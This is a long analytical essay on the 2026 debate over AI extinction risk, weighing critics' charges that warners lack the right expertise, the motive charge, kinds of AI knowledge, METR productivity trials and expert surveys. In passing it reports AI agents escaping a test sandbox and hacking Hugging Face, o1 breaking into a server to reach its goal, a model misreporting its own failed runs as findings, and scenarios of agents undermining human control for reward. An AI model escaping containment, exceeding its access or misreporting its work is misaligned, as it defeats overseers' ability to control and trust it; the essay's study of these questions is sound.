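The news site Pirate Wires later cited unnamed sources who said that a PR firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any third party (post copied to a forum by SmokingJoe, 2026, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*). If the sources are right, he misled people about how he ran his campaign, which would be a reason to trust his word less. But Hubinger and the others had by then confirmed what he reported about opinion inside the companies.

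Marcus himself objected that the warners have the wrong expertise. He accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and took Hubinger's post as corroboration. But he saw less reason to believe that such people have "broad expertise about how the world works beyond their technical expertise". In particular, he wrote that warners seem to know nothing about how war works, although a machine that set out to kill everyone would have to win a war against humanity.

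Philip Ball went further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). According to the line under the headline, working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were both sincere, but he complains that nobody asked them hard questions. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could bring about extinction, he pointed to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment got out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Ball remarked that he could have made up that story without any inside knowledge. He also thought Hubinger's 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air".

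The point about inside knowledge is good, and it applies beyond a single television interview. Christiano also relied on "public evidence from recent incidents". Staff at AI companies may well have seen things the public has not, but if they don't use them in their published arguments, outsiders can judge those arguments as well as insiders can.

Jerry Kaplan also knows the field. He earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he described the public's fear as one of systems that "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe humanity out. He called this "complete and absolute nonsense". His criticism repeats the accusation that the warnings are science fiction, but it doesn't address Christiano's argument, in which an agent undermines human control because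 doing so earns reward, not because it resents people.

Kaplan also disputed what the rogue-agent incidents showed. He thinks agents can do harm, but he wants people to worry about problems such as cybersecurity and product liability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, took a similar view of the Hugging Face attack. She said that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She added that operators could have switched the AI off at any time if they had been paying attention.

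Her explanation weakens the claim that the incident proves AI already escapes human control. It does less to weaken the warning about future systems, which is that people will give them the opportunity through haste and carelessness. A company failing to notice its own agents attacking another company is an example of this. The incident cannot show how much worse the same mistake would be with a far more capable model.

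### From "they do not know the systems" to "they know only the systems"

In the 2010s, the sceptics Brooks and Etzioni complained that people warning about AI risk did not know the systems. Marcus and Ball were now complaining, in effect, that the warners knew only the systems. Sociologists call disputes over who may speak for a science *boundary-work*, and here the boundary seems to have moved so that it excluded the warners both times. Different people made the two complaints, though, so neither pair is responsible for the other's argument.

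Etzioni surveyed AAAI fellows because he thought that people who work on AI are the right judges of how dangerous it is. If the earlier view assumes this, it contradicts the view that these people are poor judges of the danger. Anyone who relied on the fellows in 2016 has to give some weight to Hubinger and Christiano now, or explain why their opinion is different.

The two complaints are compatible if the earlier one means only that judging the risk requires technical knowledge, not that technical knowledge is enough. Judging whether a dam will hold requires knowledge of engineering, for example, but predicting how many people would die if it broke also requires knowing who lives in the valley and how fast they could leave.

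Some invented numbers show what difference this makes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence within a decade, a 50% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 40% chance that it would then kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of extinction, in line with Hubinger's "more than 10%". When superintelligence will arrive and whether people can control it are largely technical questions. Whether it could kill every human is also a question about disease, war and how people survive disasters, and Hubinger has no obvious advantage over a well-read outsider on those subjects. If Marcus persuaded this person to replace the 40% with 4%, the chance of extinction would fall to 1.2%. The chance of losing control, which Christiano's percentages are about, would still be 30%.

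So the objection somewhat weakens the authority behind Hubinger's number. It hardly affects his authority to say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, because he leads the people whose job is to find such a plan. Coxon has less authority on that subject because he worked on pretraining. Yampolskiy calls sceptics who know only how to build AI "wrong experts", and the term might fit Coxon too.

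A sceptic who demands both kinds of knowledge from others needs both too. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and Ball is a science writer, and neither is known for expertise in war. If nobody knows enough alone, it makes sense to consult several kinds of expert, including AI researchers.

Ball's headline claim, that working in the industry makes people less reliable, is harder to defend. He mentions Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which astonishes drug developers, and Hinton's views on consciousness, which exasperate cognitive scientists. In both cases an AI researcher is talking about another field, so the examples support the claim that technical knowledge isn't sufficient, but they don't show that insiders are worse than outsiders at predicting AI. Insiders might be worse, since someone whose colleagues all expect superintelligence may stop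 noticing the reasons for doubt, but Ball would need to compare the two groups' predictions to show this.

### The motive charge and Alexander's reply

People had been accusing AI companies of exaggerating the danger for profit well before Coxon resigned. On 1 July Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported one expert's opinion that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". In October Scott Alexander, the blogger who had challenged Pinker to a debate, published a reply. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the charge:

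- Hype: an AI that could kill everyone must also be good enough to buy.
- Distraction: newspapers that write about extinction have less room for plagiarism and water use.
- Regulatory capture: if AI is dangerous, the government may let only a few large, well-connected companies build it.

Alexander considers all of them "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

He first argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. He also points to Hinton and Bengio, and to people who gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Coxon probably gave up millions.

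This is good evidence that the concern does not depend on a company salary. It does not show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because Alexander does not compare the two groups' answers to the same question. His categories are also inconsistent. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, just after mentioning that Hinton quit Google. He lists Christiano among those who left, although Christiano had joined OpenAI's board five weeks earlier. The sincerity of outsiders also does not prove that executives are sincere, since executives could exploit a fear that other people honestly feel.

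Alexander's next reason is that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried about safety as more organisations entered the field, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race.

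This is the best of the three arguments. A wish to sell Claude can't explain what Amodei said ten years before Claude was on sale, and his call in September 2026 to slow AI down resembles what he wanted in 2017. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei's sincerity is little evidence that other executives are sincere. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the proposal for a coalition by asking how the company could raise more money and win. A sincere belief can also help a company sell its products.

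Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Some of the autumn's events support him. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that share prices slipped on 14 September because investors feared that companies would build fewer data centres. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to criticise their business sense, but his point is also a reason to doubt that they were acting out of greed. Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that Trump's allies then tried to make Amodei the face of "doomerism", which is not a result that a company would seek from a publicity campaign.

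On the other hand, Marcus says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever warners talk about extinction. A fall in the shares of chip makers and builders does not show that the warnings hurt Anthropic, which had not yet sold shares to the public. It was preparing to do so, and planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in share-sale documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the planned warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or hype.

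Regulatory capture is the least plausible version of the motive charge in Coxon's case. A ban on improving capabilities would hit the leading companies first, and so would Christiano's demand that they stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. A general pause might still preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller rivals, and people sometimes carry out foolish plans. Alexander's evidence makes a deliberate plot unlikely, especially one that included Coxon, Hinton and Bengio, but companies may still profit from warnings that their staff sincerely believe. In his article, Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and still thinks they are wrong, so a sceptic can reject the warnings without questioning the motives behind them.

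### Who funds the warnings and the backlash

People who warn about AI risk also questioned their critics' motives. Tyler Johnston, an AI safety advocate, wrote in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) that people linked to the AI industry were promoting much of the criticism. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identify dozens of accounts that spread the criticism, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling the safety movement a "doomer cult" or linking it to the "woke left". Each line of attack became much more common after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to political groups that the industry supports, or to Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, which funds some of those groups.

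Johnston is an advocate, and his method can't support all of his findings. He selected accounts because they were spreading the criticism, so his sample does not show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by then, and one would expect a burst of similar replies with or without coordination. Johnston also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss the fears as hype.

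He concedes that "a large number of well-funded groups" are trying to spread the warnings too, and that they deserve scepticism. A week earlier, Crozier (2026) had reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations which warn about AI. Marcus guesses that warners have raised close to a billion dollars in all. Because both the warners and a16z have so much money behind them, how often people hear an argument about AI risk is a poor guide to how many informed people believe it.

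## What it means to know what AI can do, and which risk claims depend on it

The charge of ignorance assumes that nobody can judge the risk from AI without knowing current AI systems. But a person can know AI in at least six ways, and hardly anybody knows it in all of them:

| Kind of knowledge | Someone who has it | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Building models | An engineer who trains language models | What would make the next model better? |
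| Using models daily | A programmer who hands work to AI agents | Where is the model useful, and where does it go wrong? |
| Measuring models | An evaluator who designs and runs tests | How often does the model succeed, and at which tasks? |
| How models work inside | A researcher who traces answers to a model's internal computations | Why did the model give that answer? |
| The risk literature | A theorist who has read the arguments and the replies | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? |
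| How technology spreads | An economist or a historian of technology | How soon will hospitals, banks and armies depend on the model? |

In older branches of engineering, knowing how to build something and knowing why it works tend to go together. A bridge designer can usually explain why a bridge stands up. Someone who trains a language model sets up a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, but nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. An engineer can therefore build a model without knowing why it gives a particular answer. Someone who uses the model every day may know its habits better than its builder does, but only on the tasks they give it.

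### Knowing a field without working in it

Brooks argued that people such as Musk misjudged AI because they did not work in it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), drew a distinction that weakens this inference. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field, such as training models. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work.

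Collins acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics by spending decades among its researchers. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins. The test was small and covered only talk, but public debate about risk also consists of talk.

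This kind of expertise takes a long time to get. Collins and Evans rank it above what people learn only from reading a field's papers, because reading alone does not show them which papers the specialists have stopped taking seriously. One dinner with Facebook's researchers would not have given it to Musk. But he had been co-chair of OpenAI for a year and a half by the time Brooks dismissed him, so the fact that he did not work in AI is poor evidence of what he knew.

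### Four imaginary experts

Suppose an engineer has trained language models for five years and has never read an argument about existential risk. She can tell at once whether a newspaper has described training correctly. If asked whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off, she has only her intuition, and she won't know the standard replies to it. She would not be unusual, since only 21% of the AI experts in a survey by Severin Field had heard of instrumental convergence.

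A philosopher who has read that literature closely but last used a chatbot in 2023 can still find a gap between two steps of Bostrom's argument, because the gap doesn't depend on how recently he used one. But he will go wrong when he gives examples of what AI can do. If he says in passing that AI cannot prove new theorems, he is repeating a claim that was roughly true in 2023 but no longer is.

An evaluator tests models that the public cannot use yet. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, does this kind of work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies would start operating outside their developers' control. Our evaluator knows more than the other three about what AI can do this month, though she may have promised not to reveal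 some of it. She has no special knowledge of how a government would react in an emergency.

Finally, a historian of war knows how states lose wars, how often commanders ignore good warnings and how hard it is to kill everybody in a country, let alone on Earth. Marcus complained that warners lack this knowledge. If someone tells the historian what a hostile machine could do, she can judge better than the engineer whether it would win. But she has to rely on that person's description, and if it comes from the philosopher, it will be wrong.

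None of the four can alone assess the whole argument that AI could cause human extinction. But a year of regular conversation with the evaluator might give the historian enough interactional expertise to ask good questions, even if she never learns to train models, and the evaluator could learn something about war in the same way.

### Why knowledge of capabilities is hard to get

What people know about AI goes out of date within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that the best models could barely beat at first. Six months later they were winning more than nine games in ten at its basic difficulty, so a person who had tested the models carefully at the start could have been badly wrong about them by then.

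Outsiders also cannot try the strongest models, because companies use them internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. The most capable system in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an internal one called Model 2, which is slightly stronger overall than the company's Mythos 5. Members of the public could not have learned what Model 2 could do by reading about AI or using AI products every day.

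Even among released products, people who pay often use a different model from people who don't. In September 2024 OpenAI began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Altman wrote in August 2025 that, before GPT-5 launched that month, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using a reasoning model on any given day. Millions of people had therefore formed a view of AI from daily use without using the kind of model that worried the researchers.

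Careful measurement helps, but which model comes out ahead can depend on the skill being measured. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable on software engineering by 164 to 167.

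It is also hard to tell from the benchmarks how well a model does ordinary work. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of those standards on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, for example, it gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

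When Epoch tested newer models in November, the gap between their scores on its index and their performance on its own work widened. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model how good it is would not have given a reliable answer.

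A different test that month put the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, despite its poor software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the most capable models to matter most, while Epoch chose tasks that its staff do anyway. Both rankings may be right for the tasks they cover, so two well-informed people could cite them to support opposite views of which model is better.

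Casual testing used to be a better guide to what AI models can do, because their mistakes were obvious. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, calls it "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is as good as most human experts at much of what people do on a computer but well behind them at some tasks. He writes that the gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). Someone who asks the model a few trick questions will probably find nothing wrong with it, and will still not know what it is bad at.

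### Programmers who misjudged their own tools

The best evidence that daily use can mislead comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

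The researchers divided the average time with AI by the average time without it and subtracted one, after adjusting for how hard the tasks were. A negative result means that AI saved time:

| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| The programmers' forecast | −24% |
| The programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
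| Measured result | +19% |

Programmers took about 119 minutes with AI to do a task that took 100 minutes without it, but they believed afterwards that it had taken 80. The 95% confidence interval for the change in time ran from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but even at +2% the programmers' estimate would have been off by 22 percentage points. The machine-learning experts knew how to build models, knew the study's design and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, but they predicted the effect of AI on the programmers' work no better than the economists did.

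The trial had few participants. All of them worked on code they knew unusually well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the widely reported one, that AI slows programmers down.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no change. It also warned that the experiment had become unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The tasks AI helped with most were therefore missing, and the true saving was probably larger.

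As experiments got harder to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR 2026). When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the trial, or they may have overcorrected. Of seven people who claimed a gain of ten times or more, two had produced public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated.

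These studies weaken arguments from personal experience on either side, but they are also easy to misuse. A risk sceptic who in late 2026 quotes the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI is describing models from early 2025, and is therefore relying on outdated evidence.

### Could present models cause a catastrophe now?

Whether judging the risk requires knowledge of current systems depends on which risk claim somebody has made. People who warn about AI, and people who answer them, often run together three claims:

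- Present models could cause a catastrophe now.
- Models built in the next three years could cause one.
- Any superintelligence that people built by present methods would cause one.

Judging the claim about present models, including unreleased ones, requires detailed knowledge of what they can do, how they tend to behave, what access they have and how well their developers monitor them. The charge of ignorance is strongest against people who make this claim. If the philosopher said that a model already in use could take over the world, people would be right to ask how he knew.

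The best-informed public assessments suggest that the claim was false in the summer of 2026. Anthropic argued in its report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have come to light, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

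METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Better models would weaken the argument from limited capabilities even if nothing else changed. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

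This was a fairly light review of a document. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who had read everything available would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

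The charge of ignorance is strongest against the claim that present models could end the world, but few prominent people who warn about AI risk say this. Neither Hubinger nor Coxon does.

### Could the models of the next three years?

Christiano puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control within three years at 15%. To judge that estimate, people need to know roughly what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. A mistake about the speed can matter more than a mistake about current abilities.

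By Bengio and colleagues' figures, AI agents in late 2025 could manage half-hour programming tasks, and that length was doubling every seven months. Three more years at the same rate would multiply it by about 35, to nearly 18 hours. Someone whose picture of AI was a year out of date would start from about 9 minutes and predict 5 hours, about a third of the 18-hour forecast. Someone who knew the correct starting point but thought the length doubled every four months would predict 256 hours, which is more than six weeks of full-time work and more than 14 times the 18-hour forecast.

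The rate itself may change if AI takes over AI research, as Christiano expects. How much AI already speeds up that research is therefore one of the most important facts in the debate, and Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to study it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions about risk but leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help competitors. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it.

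METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research. A person could accept both judgements, feel safe about the present models and still worry a good deal about their successors.

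Knowing how capable the coming models will be is not enough to know how safe they are. Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on forecasting AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of a figure for three years, whether 0% or 50%.

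Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people on both sides pay too much attention to capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both changed almost everything. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

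On this view, a catastrophe requires somebody to give AI power over something important, and organisations have reasons not to do that until the system has worked reliably on less important tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor think the paper-clip scenario leaves out this trial stage. If they are right, an economist who knows how slowly hospitals buy software may predict the next three years better than an engineer who knows exactly what the next model will be able to do.

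Their argument is good against predictions that AI will soon run hospitals and the power grid, but weaker for AI companies, which adopt their own models at once. Christiano's scenario takes place mostly inside such a company, where nobody has to wait for customers to adopt the models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this attack did limited damage, partly because nobody had put those agents in charge of anything vital. People who build models have no special knowledge of whether companies will stay that careful while racing each other, because that is a question about institutions.

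### Would any superintelligence built by present methods?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different sort of claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is not tied to a date, and it would not become false if next year's models were disappointing, so a list of what current models can do is almost irrelevant to it.

Stuart Russell explained why such a claim can matter even when the danger is far off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he asked whether people who detected an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069 would say it was too soon to worry. When to start work depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. He answered Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars by writing that AI researchers are more like people planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. Russell's argument doesn't require the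 danger to be imminent, but present systems still matter to it, because anyone estimating how long the safety work will take has to know what it has achieved so far.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described two ways of thinking about such risks in early 2022, in the introduction to a series of blog posts. In the *Engineering* approach, people start from faults in existing systems and ask which of them will get worse. In the *Philosophy* approach, they reason directly about very advanced systems, often through thought experiments such as the paper-clip machine, and draw only loosely on current systems. People in both groups may worry about AI with the wrong goals, but an engineer will point to Facebook's recommendation system and a philosopher to the arguments in Bostrom's book. The two groups differ more in their priorities. Philosophers tend to think that more data will fix a self-driving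 car's mistakes, and they worry about situations in which people could not supply the right data even in principle.

Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side, and estimated that the typical machine-learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for the Philosophy approach. He came to think, on engineering grounds, that these researchers underrated it. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For example, enough uranium packed together starts a chain reaction that a small lump can't sustain. Language models had already surprised people in this way. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had trained it specifically to do that. If larger systems keep acquiring abilities that smaller ones lack, someone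 who looks only at present faults will miss some future ones. Anthropic acknowledged the same possibility in 2026, when it listed sudden change with scale among the limitations of its own assessment.

Steinhardt also thought the philosophers undervalued data. He disagreed with them most in believing that well-chosen experiments on current systems can teach people a lot about later ones. If he was right, someone who doesn't know current models can understand the case for worrying about superintelligence, but will judge its strength less well than someone who knows them.

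Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book took up this point in September 2025. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in *More Was Possible* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares had worked out their theory long before modern language models and had not revised it enough in light of them. She thought their case relied on a sudden leap in capabilities that the book did little to defend. The book also compares AI training to evolution, which "trained" people to spread their genes, yet people invented contraception. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in his review that developers, unlike evolution, can look at what they are producing and correct it along the way.

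The theory predates language models, but that would be a fault only if the models had contradicted it. The stronger accusation, that the authors ignore language models, is false. They explain how developers train one, and they discuss a test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found another way in, started the server itself and got what it was looking for. The authors think this is what we should expect from training a system to succeed.

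Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of being out of date by saying that their argument does not depend on the machine's design. It assumes only that developers produce a very capable system by rewarding results, without being able to choose or check what it ends up wanting, and language models fit that description. They would say that a chatbot's good behaviour proves little, because a system can know what people want without wanting it too. They also argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everybody, and that the methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. This does not require a sudden leap, since even gradual progress has to produce such a system at some point.

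This answers the complaint about the theory's age but does not justify the certainty in the book's title. Developers might cross the line safely if methods that work on weaker systems usually keep working on slightly stronger ones, but probably not if the methods tend to fail without warning. Which is more likely depends on how training shapes a model's goals as the model grows, and experiments on current models provide evidence about that, as Steinhardt argued they would. A philosopher who has not used a chatbot since 2023 can follow the whole dispute, but he would need to talk to the people who run those experiments to estimate how likely everyone is to die.

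## What surveys show about AI researchers' knowledge and concern

If people worry about AI because they do not know current systems, researchers who know more about AI should worry less. Several teams have asked AI researchers how worried they are. Severin Field also asked what they knew, so his small survey is the most direct evidence on the charge of ignorance.

### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

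For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a questionnaire to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied, 111 in total. Two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey.

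Respondents rated their own familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". This is the share who chose one of the two lowest ratings, meaning that they knew the name at most:

| Concept | Subject | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |
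| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| The AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

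In the survey on instrumental convergence, 21% of the experts said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. The abstract wrongly says that only 21% "had heard of" it. About another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is probably higher because the remaining 63% includes people who knew only the name. Still, most of these experts did not know one of the main steps in the argument for AI risk, at least by name. Some must have accepted the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

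The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. In what Field calls the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is generally exaggerated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who held the tool view tended to know less about AI safety.

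That tendency was weak. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that others overstate the catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how much people agreed. In the conclusion, Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, which this figure does not support.

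Some of the more impressive percentages are based on few people. Among respondents who said they knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Only 23% of the sample, or about 25 people, claimed to know the concept that well, so the 15% is about four people. Safety researchers, nearly all of whom strongly rejected the statement, probably made up a good part of the 25.

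But Field also found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts. That seems to support the charge of ignorance, though the concepts have little to do with current capabilities. A Markov random field, for example, is a mathematical model of which variables in a problem depend on which others, and researchers often used it to analyse images before deep learning took over. An engineer could understand Markov random fields thoroughly without knowing whether an AI agent can do a day's programming, and someone who hands work to AI agents every day may never have heard the term.

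Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The correlation between knowledge and worry fits that explanation, but we would also expect it if worry came first, since people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it than people who think the idea is silly. A third possibility is that joining a group such as the Cambridge fellowship makes people both more worried and better read. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

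### Education as a remedy

Both sides in this debate tend to think their opponents would change their minds if they knew more, and Field ran a small experiment that bears on this. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. One was by Stuart Russell, and one was a general warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The third came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects very rapid progress. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention human-level AI or extinction. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading.

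They became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects. This is only weak evidence that education doesn't work. The reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

The comments help explain why the readings failed to persuade people. One respondent complained that the writers "extrapolate naively" from a graph, and pointed out that by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. Another compared the argument to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, which assumed that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. These people understood the argument and thought it was bad. More reading of the same kind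 probably wouldn't persuade them, but evidence that the trends were continuing might.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

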